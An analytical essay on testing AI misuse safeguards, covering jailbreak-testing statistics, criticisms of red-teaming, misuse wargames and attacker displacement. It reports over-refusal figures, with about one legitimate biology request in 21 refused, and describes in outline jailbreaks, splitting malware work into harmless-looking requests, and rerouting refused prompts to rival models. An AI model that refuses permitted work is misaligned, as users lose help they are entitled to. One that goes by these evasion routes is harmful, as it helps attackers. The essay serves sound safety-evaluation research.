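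The cheaper models in the same family refused fewer of the high-risk biology prompts, with GPT-6 Sol refusing 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. A user who gets a refusal from Astra might only need to switch to another OpenAI model to get an answer, though these figures also exclude the safeguards around each model in the finished product.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards switched on, yet its tests found the lowest refusal rate in the Astra column. The two organisations used different requests and different standards for what a model should refuse, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another. SecureBio has also noted that the answers a model does give vary in how dangerous they are. The comparison between the two models is more useful, and it shows a drawback. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 99% of harmless biology requests and Astra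 allowed 95.3%, so about one legitimate request in 21 now fails instead of one in 100. Some customers annoyed by refusals will pay for a workaround, such as the platform described in the previous section, which rerouted scientists' refused prompts to a competitor.

OpenAI also hired four private firms to find jailbreaks, and none found one that met its grading criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write software exploits, and the company added protections against them. The internal team may have succeeded because it could read the model's reasoning, or because it had more computing power. Either explanation is a reason not to treat the four firms' result as proof that no jailbreak existed. OpenAI doesn't treat it as proof, and accepts that any model built with current methods probably has some universal jailbreaks.

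### What a run with no successes can prove

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard and every one fails. The true success rate, p, may still be above zero. The chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. At any higher rate, the team would probably have seen at least one success. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, and dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of it, here 3/300.

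An upper bound of 1% on the attack success rate is not very reassuring for a product with millions of users. If a weakness lets through one attempt in 100,000, a run of 300 attempts would miss it 99.7% of the time, but a million attempts after release would yield about ten successes. The team would need roughly 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is feasible for automated attackers but not for human experts. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the harm, since ten sets of accurate instructions for spreading a pathogen might matter, while ten extra scam messages hardly would.

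Success rates per attempt can also mislead because real attackers try again. A model that withstands 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 independent ones. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of Astra account for this. An automated attacker adjusts its approach after each answer, and if it gets, say, 100 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI says Astra did better than earlier models by this measure.

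The calculation for 300 attempts assumes that they are independent. If a team tries thirty slight variations of each of ten ideas, it may learn little more than from ten attempts, for which the upper bound is about 26%. An expert's attempts are hardly ever independent, because a good attacker learns from each failure, so an expert run is better understood as a search than as a random sample. If the team finds nothing, it can report who searched, with what access and for how long, but it can't turn the result into a probability by counting the prompts.

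### When later attackers differ from the testers

More attempts reduce sampling error, which comes from seeing only some of the attempts that similar attackers might make. They don't help if attackers behave differently after release. Suppose testers make a million independent attempts without a success, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at three in a million. After release, one attempt in every hundred uses an approach that no tester thought of, and it works half the time. The overall success rate is then one in 200, more than 1,600 times the upper bound. Another million failed attempts of the same kind would halve the upper bound without changing the real rate.

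The Iranian actor who split up a malware project is an example of such a difference. Testers could send any number of openly malicious prompts in a run and never find a weakness to split-up requests. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes splitting up work this way, but the threat model only helps if testers act it out.

Testers can be more sophisticated than real attackers as well as more limited. Real attacks are often cruder than those in academic papers, as Majumdar and colleagues note, and most testing is in English. An organiser who recruits brilliant English-speaking engineers might learn a lot about rare, ingenious attacks but little about ordinary scammers writing in Khmer. CSET (2025), summarising a workshop with academics, officials and companies, observes that every red-team exercise contains predictions about how a model will affect the world. Organisers make these predictions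 when they choose the team and the scenarios, and if a prediction is wrong, the exercise will miss some of the model's real effects.

A run also holds the attacker's environment fixed. The outside firms that tested Astra worked through an interface built for them, whereas an ordinary user has an account that OpenAI can watch more closely, restrict or close. This may make misuse harder for a real attacker than for a tester, but a real attacker can also open a new account or switch to another provider, which makes it easier. A run against a fixed interface leaves out both the account restrictions and the ways around them, and there is no reason to expect the two omissions to cancel out.

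Some safeguards only work over time. Anthropic's measures for the models under its stricter protections include offline monitoring, threat intelligence, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and a process for responding quickly to new ones. A few hours of jailbreak attempts against a fixed version would test almost none of this. Such a test could make a weak system look better than a strong one if the strong system lets slightly more through at first but its developer notices and responds much faster.

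Developers can partly account for the passage of time by rerunning old attacks. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no material loss of protection against the jailbreaks it retested. These reruns are useful because a change meant to fix one weakness may reopen another. But rerunning them shows little about what attackers will invent next. To find that out, developers need repeated rounds in which the red team can respond to each repair.

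### Criticisms of AI red-teaming

Many critics object that red teams attack the model instead of the system around it. At DEF CON in 2024, CSET found that people mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean prompting a language model, and treated attacks on the surrounding software as a separate activity. CSET's later workshop summary illustrates the problem with the example of a hacker, whose advantage from using a model depends on their existing skill, how they use the model, and the network they are attacking. Testing the model in isolation may reveal something about skill and use, but it can't account for the network.

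Another criticism is that a successful jailbreak is only loosely connected to real harm. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, about the 40-fold figure, that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Researchers can get closer to measuring harm with an uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. In one, AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet, though a feasible protocol is still a long way from a weapon. RAND has made a similar comparison with plans for biological attacks. Uplift studies are slower than jailbreak tests and measure something different, so a developer needs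 both.

Feffer and colleagues make the harshest criticism. They argue that because the field has no agreed scope or criteria for red-teaming, offering it as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater". They object to using the term to reassure regulators, but accept that companies may do valuable work in private. Their evidence is also getting old. The Astra card is much more specific about threats, access and grading than the exercises they reviewed, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Even so, OpenAI wrote the policies, set the standard for a qualifying jailbreak and chose which results to publish. Readers who learn that four firms found no qualifying jailbreak still have to trust OpenAI's judgment of what would have qualified.

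To make results easier to interpret, CSET suggests that red teams test each model with and without its safeguards to show how much the safeguards contribute. AISI already does something similar when it checks whether a jailbroken model answers about as accurately as an unprotected one. CSET also proposes measuring how much testers had to alter a prompt before it worked. That would be easy to calculate but a poor measure of effort, because a very small change may take weeks to discover.

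Defenders of red-teaming attribute these faults to how people use the method rather than to the method itself. Majumdar and colleagues, who favour the wider sense of the term, point to cybersecurity, where red teams test buildings and staff as well as software. CSET likewise recommends testing whole systems, along with limited releases so that developers can see how real users behave. OpenAI's tests of Astra with its safeguards are already a step towards whole-system testing. A fuller exercise could give the red team ordinary accounts, let it open new ones after a ban, and test whether investigators who haven't been told about the exercise connect the accounts.

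This reply is convincing about the scope of a test. Red-teaming need not be limited to one model and a list of prompts, and a developer that wants to know whether its monitoring works should attack it. But a wider test costs more, so developers will repeat it less often, and each new version of the model makes the last result less relevant. Some of the system is also outside the developer's control. OpenAI can let its red team attack its own filters and account checks, but it can't require a rival to offer its models as the next target, and a bank won't freeze payments over a simulated fraud.

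## How a misuse wargame is built and played

Players in a wargame can take the roles of a rival developer that a red team can't attack, a bank, and a gang trying to rob the bank's customers. The game can therefore include decisions outside any one developer's control, although the players only guess what the real decision-makers would do. Whether the game shows attackers adapting depends on choices its designers make before play begins. In most of the AI exercises described below, the designers appear to have written the attacker's moves in advance.

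### The question and the scenario

Suppose a designer wants to build a game about the romance-scam gang from the first section. To study how quickly a bank hears about the fraud, the designer needs people to play the developer and the bank, but can write the gang's moves beforehand. To study where the gang goes after a ban, the designer needs someone to play the gang and rules that give it somewhere to go, because scripted moves would only reproduce the designer's own guess.

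*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) sets out the questions behind a series of exercises that RAND, the American research organisation, runs on crises involving advanced AI. The researchers wanted to know which issues players struggled to make sense of, which capabilities players wished they had, and which playbooks, or prepared plans, needed writing. All three questions concern the people responding to a crisis rather than whoever caused it. This focus is reasonable for researchers who advise governments, and it explains much of the rest of their design.

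The scenario describes the crisis and the world around it. RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are much as they are today, apart from any changes the scenario specifies. This keeps players from arguing about the future, but it leaves out any improvement in defences over those months.

Scenario designers also decide which safeguards have already failed. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, ran a tabletop exercise on the misuse of AI tools for biology. According to NTI (2025), the scenario showed senior people from government, industry, academia and think tanks how devastating such misuse could be. Participants can learn a lot about preparation and response from an exercise like this, but they can't learn how likely a safeguard is to stop the attacker,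 because the designers decided beforehand that the attacker would succeed.

### Roles and information

A game can show how an organization responds, such as a bank ignoring a warning, only if someone plays that organization. In the RAND runs that Smith and colleagues report, ten or more participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Players represented the interests of their office but didn't have to imitate the person who holds it. A group like this can reveal a disagreement between the State Department and the Treasury, but not whether an AI company would hand over its logs, because nobody plays the company.

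Who plays the roles also matters. In one RAND scenario, nine of the 12 participants in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials. RAND recruits widely because it expects people with different experience to notice different problems. But a junior analyst's choices as secretary of defence are better evidence of which issues a bright person would raise than of what a real secretary of defence would do.

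A live adversary also needs a goal, and its wording can change how the game unfolds. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes three small tests in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the models set their own agendas, they avoided war, even after the designers gave one country extra tactical nuclear weapons. The designers then told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. Each test had only a few runs, and a nuclear crisis between AI models is very different from fraud, but the wording of a goal could plausibly matter in a misuse game too. A player told to make money from romance scams will keep looking for a way back to the chatbot, while one told only to make money may drop romance and start posing as a law firm. A change of target can therefore appear only if the goal is broad enough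 to allow it.

Designers then decide what each side knows. A misuse game should hide some things from each side, as the umpire did in Kriegsspiel. A real gang sees a refusal but not the filter's settings, and a real developer usually loses track of a user after a ban. If both sides can see everything, the gang will adapt faster and the developer will notice more than they would in reality.

In the RAND scenario Robot Insurgency, not knowing who was behind an attack strongly shaped the players' discussion. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack would be an act of war and the United States should act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If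 an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do all of this at once, and participants in all four runs asked for a faster way to identify the source of an attack. They also looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

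Another cyber wargame, which its designers describe in The Cipher Brief, took the opposite approach. Its teams had only 10 to 20 minutes to prepare a briefing for a mock president, so the scenario stipulated that particular intelligence agencies were highly confident in their findings. The teams then spent their time on how to respond to the attack. This design leaves more time than Robot Insurgency does for working out a response in detail, but it hides the confusion that Robot Insurgency exposes. Neither choice is wrong, but players will probably ask for better attribution if the designer withholds the culprit's name.

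### Moves, turns and new events

When players choose from a fixed menu of options, their choices are easy to compare across runs, but they can't do anything the designer didn't think of. If the gang can only reword its request, open a new account or give up, no player can try the biology platform's trick of sending refused prompts to a competitor's model. Free-form moves allow that kind of surprise, but they are harder to compare and require more judgment from the adjudicator.

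Many games fall somewhere between the two. RAND's players hear courses of action from a simulated staff, discuss them and recommend a way forward, but they can also come up with their own. In Robot Insurgency, players brainstormed ways to attack the rogue AI agents, from cutting off one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a different restriction. An AI model played Russia in an Arctic conflict with NATO, and each turn it had to produce a single national decision, which could have several actions attached. This rule forces the adversary to make trade-offs. It would suit a state better than a loose criminal network, whose members may try different things at once without telling one another.

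The format of moves may affect how AI players behave. In the War on the Rocks tests, models made free-form moves and began without set goals, and they mostly found ways out of the crisis. Kenneth Payne gave AI players goals and a menu of moves, and they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. As the War on the Rocks article points out, this comparison can't show whether the menu or the goals made the difference.

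The same article warns that wargames give players a strong bias towards action. In a misuse game, this bias probably makes attackers look more persistent than they are. Someone playing an attacker is unlikely to stop after the first refusal, though some real users surely do. Threat reports can't correct this error because they don't say how often banned users return.

The number of turns limits how many rounds of adaptation a game can show. If the developer moves first in every turn and the gang replies, the first turn shows how the gang deals with the original safeguard. In the second, the developer changes the safeguard and the gang adapts to the change once. Two turns would therefore show less adaptation than had already occurred in the contest over Claude's hidden reasoning.

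The length of a turn also matters. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of Anthropic's ban. If each turn represented six months, the ban and the return would fall in the same turn, and the ban would seem to have done nothing. If each turn represented one day, players would see the ban work but would never get as far as a new law.

Organisers can also introduce events during play, which wargamers call injects, such as a leaked jailbreak, a newspaper story or the release of a rival model. An inject guarantees that players face something rare within the two hours available, but it can't show whether the event would have happened otherwise. Smith and colleagues say that in the second turn of a RAND game the crisis usually gets worse, or sometimes moves in an unexpected direction. If it gets worse whatever the players did, they receive news of the crisis but no feedback on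 their first decision.

### The review afterwards

At the end of a RAND game, the facilitator asks players to judge their earlier decisions with hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to identify actions that could have prevented or softened it. A notetaker records the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players mention or imply. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

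Deciding what a discussion implied takes judgment, so two analysts might draw up different lists. The list also records what players wanted, not whether it would have helped. Running the game again with those capabilities added, to see whether they make a difference, would be considerably more informative than another list. Smith and colleagues at RAND suggest doing this for Robot Insurgency, with players who can quickly trace an attack or with better-protected infrastructure.

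In the review of a game with a live attacker, the organisers can ask the player why they changed providers, which is one advantage over any threat report. The answer gives the player's reasons, not a real criminal's, but the organisers could then rerun the game without the safeguard to see whether the player still changes providers.

### Criminal misuse of a fictional model

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercises closest to the subject of AI misuse, which took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec, and based them on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

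Each country held one session, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, which gave the officials some leverage over the company. But using it meant admitting that they had failed to govern a product they had promoted, and damaging what they regarded as a strategic asset. In the second turn, the officials lost this leverage when a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints.

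Participants had no agreed thresholds for when AI-enabled attacks become a national emergency, so they spent time debating whether there was a crisis instead of responding to it. They wanted governments to settle those thresholds in advance. National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were to such attacks, so the cabinet couldn't tell which to protect first.

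The second difficulty was evaluating FlowGPT's risks. The cabinet had no trustworthy way to do this itself and had to rely on an account from the developer, which had obvious reasons to play the risks down. Participants concluded that governments need independent technical capacity to evaluate AI models.

A related problem was that the developer chose what to tell the government. Participants wanted structured channels for this information and suggested that public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to demand more of it. They thought giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical advice would be more useful than issuing a broad warning or staying silent. They disagreed over whether to share threat intelligence only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

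The same issues dominated all three sessions, which lends the findings some support, but three groups of officials playing the same scenario is a small sample. The finding on independent evaluation partly follows from the design, because the scenario left the cabinet without a trustworthy assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercises, also conducts this kind of evaluation, so it may have an interest in that finding. The finding on thresholds is more convincing, because nothing in the design made the officials argue about definitions, and a cabinet could have declared an emergency in the first ten minutes.

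The exercises provide much less evidence about attackers. The officials played the cabinet, and Shamir and colleagues mention no player for the criminals. The open-weight competitor to FlowGPT arrived in the second turn as part of the scenario, and nothing suggests that a cabinet could have prevented this by handling FlowGPT differently. The exercise was therefore a useful test of whether a plan that relied on one developer would survive the release of an open-weight substitute. Although the second turn resembles displacement from a hosted model to an open-weight one, it could not test whether criminals would switch, how long this would take them, or whether a crackdown on FlowGPT would be the reason.

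A few changes would turn the game into a test of displacement. A live criminal team could choose between FlowGPT, the open-weight model and working without AI, each with a cost. The organisers could then have some cabinets tighten FlowGPT's safeguards and others leave them alone. If the criminals moved to the open-weight model equally often in both cases, the tighter safeguards probably weren't the cause.

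### The Infinite Potential games

The European exercises use a RAND format called "The Day After", in which a group of decision-makers works through a hypothetical crisis. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND used the format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems. RAND now runs Day After games about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a platform called Infinite Potential. AGI is a hypothetical and much-disputed kind of AI that, on one definition, could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. A game takes two hours and players need no preparation, so RAND can run it many times with different groups.

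According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of these simulations, but its published reports cover far fewer. One report covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026 in five scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise. Another covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026 that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. The two reports probably include some of the same games, since one of the five scenarios in the first is about European energy, so adding their totals could count those games twice.

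Viral Uplift is the scenario most clearly about misuse; many of the others have little to do with it. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants argued about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Such monitoring would help even against an attacker who had got round every restriction on AI models, because it doesn't depend on knowing which model the attacker used.

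RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the Societal Warfare scenario is also partly about misuse. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs in an online influence campaign, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was behind the events in time to respond, and noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first without clear communication from federal agencies. RAND also reports that the players found that hostile messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies. This is plausible, but the game can't have shown it, because nobody played the public. The messages succeeded because the designers or the players assumed they would.

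The table lists the four scenarios discussed here.

| Scenario | Published games | The crisis | Does it concern misuse? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A pandemic from an AI-generated virus, and a race for similar weapons | Yes | Shenk and colleagues |
| Societal Warfare | 7, June 2025 to April 2026 | A Chinese influence campaign, then physical attacks on AI infrastructure | Partly | RAND |
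| Cyber Surprise | 6, in 2025 | A Chinese AI system that closes off US spies' access to networks, then a wave of cyberattacks | Only loosely, since the system is China's own | Faster, Please! |
| Robot Insurgency | 4, from spring 2025 | A deadly cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls | No, though players first suspect states and terrorists | Smith and colleagues |

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes how readily players of Cyber Surprise escalated. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining American access before it disappeared. The game would need a Chinese player to explore whether China would then have backed down or retaliated.

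The description of the method strongly suggests that the adversary's moves were scripted. Smith and colleagues say that players face "a predeveloped scenario over two turns". In Robot Insurgency, the second turn begins a week after the first, and players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through digital systems around the world. They receive this news even if they spent the first turn trying to shut those systems down. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs, but these sharpened the next group's discussion and did not respond to anything players had done. The reports on Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare describe the same format and mention no live opponent, so those adversaries were very probably scripted too.

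These games test how defenders respond to an attacker whose adaptation is assumed in advance and written into the script. In a sense they reverse single-run red-teaming, because the defenders can respond but the attack is fixed. A fixed script lets ten groups face the same pandemic, and if most of them struggle with the same decision, the organisers know that the difficulty doesn't come from an unusually clever opponent in one of the games. But if the script has a terrorist acquire a second AI model, running it with ten groups doesn't produce ten observations of terrorists switching models.

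### An adversary that changed targets

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees, from both parties, played the US government against an AI agent playing China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built the agent and named it Red Kraken. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent drew on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS calls the event both a tabletop exercise and a wargame. Under the definitions used here, it counts as a wargame because the opponent reacted to the players.

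The scenario begins in the summer of 2027. China holds a huge military exercise that effectively quarantines Taiwan, and US intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on the US transport networks that would carry troops and supplies. China wants to delay the American deployment and create political pressure in the United States. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) adds that the players had to decide which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that run them, without knowing whether China intended to invade.

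Each side had a limited number of tokens to distribute over ten possible targets, which CSIS calls attack surfaces. Half of them belonged to traditional transport infrastructure, namely roads, airports, freight railways, ports and the tracking of activity at sea. The rest related to AI and the information it relies on: misinformation, the targeting of credentials, logistics optimisation, the manipulation of sensors, and prompt injection, which tricks an AI system into following an attacker's instructions. A side won a surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

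The targets shifted over three moves.

1. The US team spread its defences over traditional infrastructure and AI weaknesses. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running.
2. The US team protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again and also went after logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers, terminals and government customers.
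3. The US team kept defending a broad range of targets. Red Kraken attacked undefended AI-enabled logistics software, including the data used to forecast demand, schedule cargo and route scarce capacity. It had moved from disrupting systems directly to corrupting the information behind people's decisions.

CSIS concludes that each defensive choice revealed the Americans' priorities and let the attacker move towards whatever they had protected less. The third move and the new half of the second fit this well. The return to the ports is harder to explain this way, since the US team had just protected the main transport hubs. Perhaps the ports were still weak, or Red Kraken considered them valuable enough to attack anyway.

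The scoring rule also encouraged these shifts. CSIS doesn't give the number of tokens, so suppose that each side had 20. If the defenders put two on every surface, an attacker who can see this needs five to win any one of them, and so can win four. If the defenders leave a surface empty, the attacker needs only three to win it. With equal numbers of tokens, the defenders can't protect every surface from an attacker who moves second, because at least one surface will always hold two tokens or fewer. A simple program could find that surface without any information about China. CSIS could run the same game against such a program and compare the targets to learn how much Red Kraken's training contributed.

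It is also unclear how freely the agent chose. Defense One reports that a summary given to journalists just before play began already described attacks with stolen credentials, interference with logistics and routing systems, a misinformation campaign and a final scenario involving prompt injection. The summary may have described some of the ten surfaces, or the designers may have written some of the events in advance and left Red Kraken to decide where to put its tokens. Play took place behind closed doors, and the most detailed public account comes from the people who built the game. Most likely, the designers scripted the crisis and fixed the list of targets, and the agent chose among those targets in response to play.

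Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the congressional players, was impressed. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he compares the system to "a trained AI agent of foreign power" and wonders whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security make full use of the way such agents respond to decisions. CSIS wants Congress to go further by testing draft bills against them. Red Kraken may not closely resemble Beijing, but even an imperfect agent can show players what happens after they commit their defences, which a script can't do.

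The game simulated a state's attack on infrastructure rather than the misuse of one released model. According to the event notice, CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), it was meant to examine what happens if China obtains AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software vulnerabilities, so China's access to such capabilities was part of the premise. The US team defended ports and software, and could not ban an account, tighten a filter or warn another AI developer. Red Kraken's shifts are changes of target and method, so they provide no evidence about how attackers move between accounts or providers.

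A misuse game could use the same structure. The ten surfaces might represent several AI providers, an open-weight model, a bank and a few kinds of victim. Each institution would have its own players, and other players would act as a gang, seeing only what a real gang would see. None of the exercises described here did this. The European games were about misuse but had no live attacker, and the CSIS game, which did have one, was about a different subject.

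## What changes when attackers respond to a safeguard

A safeguard can stop nearly all misuse of one model and still do little to protect victims, because the attackers may move elsewhere. The published exercises on AI misuse had no live attacker who could choose to move, so there is little direct evidence about that choice. Some arithmetic shows how much the safeguard's benefit could depend on it. Research on terrorism offers a partial check, because governments have spent decades watching attackers react to new defences.

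### A simple model of displacement

Suppose romance-scam gangs can choose among several routes, such as chatbots from different companies. Let q_i be the share of gangs that use route i, and let L_i be the expected harm each gang does by that route, which depends on how often its attempts work and how much victims lose each time one does. If the shares never change, expected harm per gang is the sum of q_i L_i over all routes. If every gang can switch freely to the most profitable route and gains exactly what its victims lose, expected harm per gang is the largest L_i.

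In this example, which uses invented numbers, a gang can expect to steal $3,000 a month with its usual chatbot, $2,500 with a rival company's chatbot and $2,400 with an open-weight model. The values of L_i, in thousands of dollars, are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.4. All the gangs start with the usual chatbot, and its developer then adds a safeguard that cuts the first value from 3.0 to 0.2.

| What the gangs do next | Expected harm per gang | Fall from 3.0 |
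|---|---|---|
| All stay with the usual chatbot | 0.2 | 93% |
| Half stay and half move to the rival's chatbot | 1.35 | 55% |
| All move to the rival's chatbot | 2.5 | 17% |
| All move to the open-weight model, because the rival has copied the safeguard | 2.4 | 20% |
| All give up | 0 | 100% |

If the gangs can switch models freely, most of the safeguard's strength does nothing to reduce harm. A much weaker safeguard that cut 3.0 to 2.5 would also have reduced harm by 17%, and any additional strength only gives the gangs more reason to switch. When the rival copies the safeguard, the reduction grows by just three percentage points, because the open-weight model is nearly as good as the rival's.

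But switching usually costs something. If the gang looks only one month ahead, it gains 2.5 by moving to the rival's chatbot instead of 0.2 by staying, so it will move only if switching costs less than 2.3. If it expects to operate for ten months, it will move unless the one-off cost reaches 23. The same obstacle is therefore less likely to stop a patient gang from switching than one that wants quick money.

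Switching costs can also make a stronger safeguard leave victims worse off than a weaker one would. Suppose that another route would bring the gangs 2.5, but moving to it costs them 1.0. If the safeguard cuts the usual route to 1.6, the gangs stay, since moving would leave them with only 1.5, and the victims lose 1.6. If a stronger safeguard cuts it to 0.2, the gangs move and the victims lose 2.5. This holds at least when all gangs face the same cost and that cost doesn't reduce the victims' losses. Real gangs differ, so no developer could tune a safeguard this finely, and it would be reckless to try with biological weapons.

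Harm can even rise above its level before the safeguard if attackers' gains differ from victims' losses. If the gangs' best alternative is a form of blackmail that earns them 2.5 but does 4.0 of harm, a successful safeguard against romance scams increases total harm by a third.

### Which of these numbers a test can supply

A red-team run can measure how well attacks still work on the route it tests, but the 0.2 also depends on whether a gang can turn a persuasive message into stolen money. The red team could test the open-weight model the same way, but it would normally need a rival's consent to attack the rival's product at any scale.

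Testers can also estimate part of what switching takes by timing themselves as they set up an open-weight model and adding the cost of the computing. They can't measure whether a gang knows how to do this, trusts the substitute or would rather move to other work. A wargame with a person playing the attacker can help with these questions. But if the designers print a switching cost of 1.0 on a card and players switch because another option is listed at 2.3, the result only reflects the designers' guess.

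Neither method reveals the shares q_i. For those, investigators would have to compare records from several companies.

### Terrorists and airport metal detectors

Economists who study terrorism now tend to model the government as choosing its defences first and the terrorists as choosing their attacks in response, as *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains. The best-known test of this idea concerns the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973.

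An early study by William Landes found far fewer aircraft hijackings in the three years after airports introduced metal detectors. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, also looked at other kinds of attack. Using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, they estimated how each type of attack depended on past attacks of every type, then looked for changes when a new policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies led, in the long run, to fewer sieges with hostages but more assassinations.

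The extent of the substitution is less certain. The University of Alabama's press release *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* says that Enders found one-for-one substitution into kidnappings and other attacks that take similar planning. The harm could have changed even if the number of attacks did not. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the human toll was greater. This resembles the blackmail example, in which a defence works but the victims as a whole end up worse off.

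Criminologists have challenged the idea that displacement is the normal result. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) re-examined the effect of metal detectors using a different database and studied only groups that had attacked aviation before. These groups are a better sample because the detectors had blocked their route. Some alternative attacks increased, while others fell even though the detectors did nothing to prevent them. Criminologists call the second effect a "diffusion of benefits", and the displacement model above omits it. It could happen with AI too, for instance if a ban breaks up a gang that was also running other frauds.

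The same dispute exists over countries. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, argues that terrorists probe for the government with the weakest defences and send their best team there. Each government then has a reason to spend more on pushing attacks towards its neighbours, and together they overspend. He notes that no transnational attack took place on American soil in 2000, yet 200 of that year's 426 attacks were on American interests. This is consistent with displacement but doesn't establish it, because the attackers may always have found embassies and businesses abroad more convenient. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether security measures introduced after the 11 September 2001 attacks pushed terrorism from the United States to American targets overseas, and found no support for this.

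Some would-be hijackers may have given up. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* reports fewer new hijacking attempts once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more certain, and fewer attempts to divert planes to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. But hijackings would also have fallen if people had turned to kidnapping instead. In its summary of a systematic review, Public Safety Canada reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and says only that metal detectors "may" have displaced attacks.

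Displacement after metal detectors seems to have been real but was probably incomplete, somewhere between the top and bottom of the range in the example. People who misuse AI may switch more readily, since a scammer may need only a new account to change chatbots, while a hijacker who takes up kidnapping needs new skills, premises and accomplices. This is an argument from how hard it is to switch, and the terrorism data can't confirm it.

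### Risk models that gave attackers fixed probabilities

A dispute over bioterrorism shows how hard it is to model an adaptive attacker. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a computer model to assess the risk from 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent they would choose, and the model treated those decisions much like chance events, such as the path of a hurricane.

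In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, called this a fundamental problem, because terrorists watch the country's defences and adjust their tactics to exploit any weakness. It concluded that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". DHS had fixed these probabilities, the q_i above, in advance. If the government stockpiled a vaccine against one agent, the model would count the whole reduction in harm from that agent as a benefit unless the experts also revised their estimates of what terrorists would use instead. The committee added that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack, so it made little sense to calculate a series of attacks from the same inputs.

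The committee proposed three replacements. The first was a decision model in which the terrorist picks the best option. In the second, the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and responds, and the defender then limits the damage with what it has bought. The third was a game-theoretic model that allowed for chance in the consequences. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS corrected the faults.

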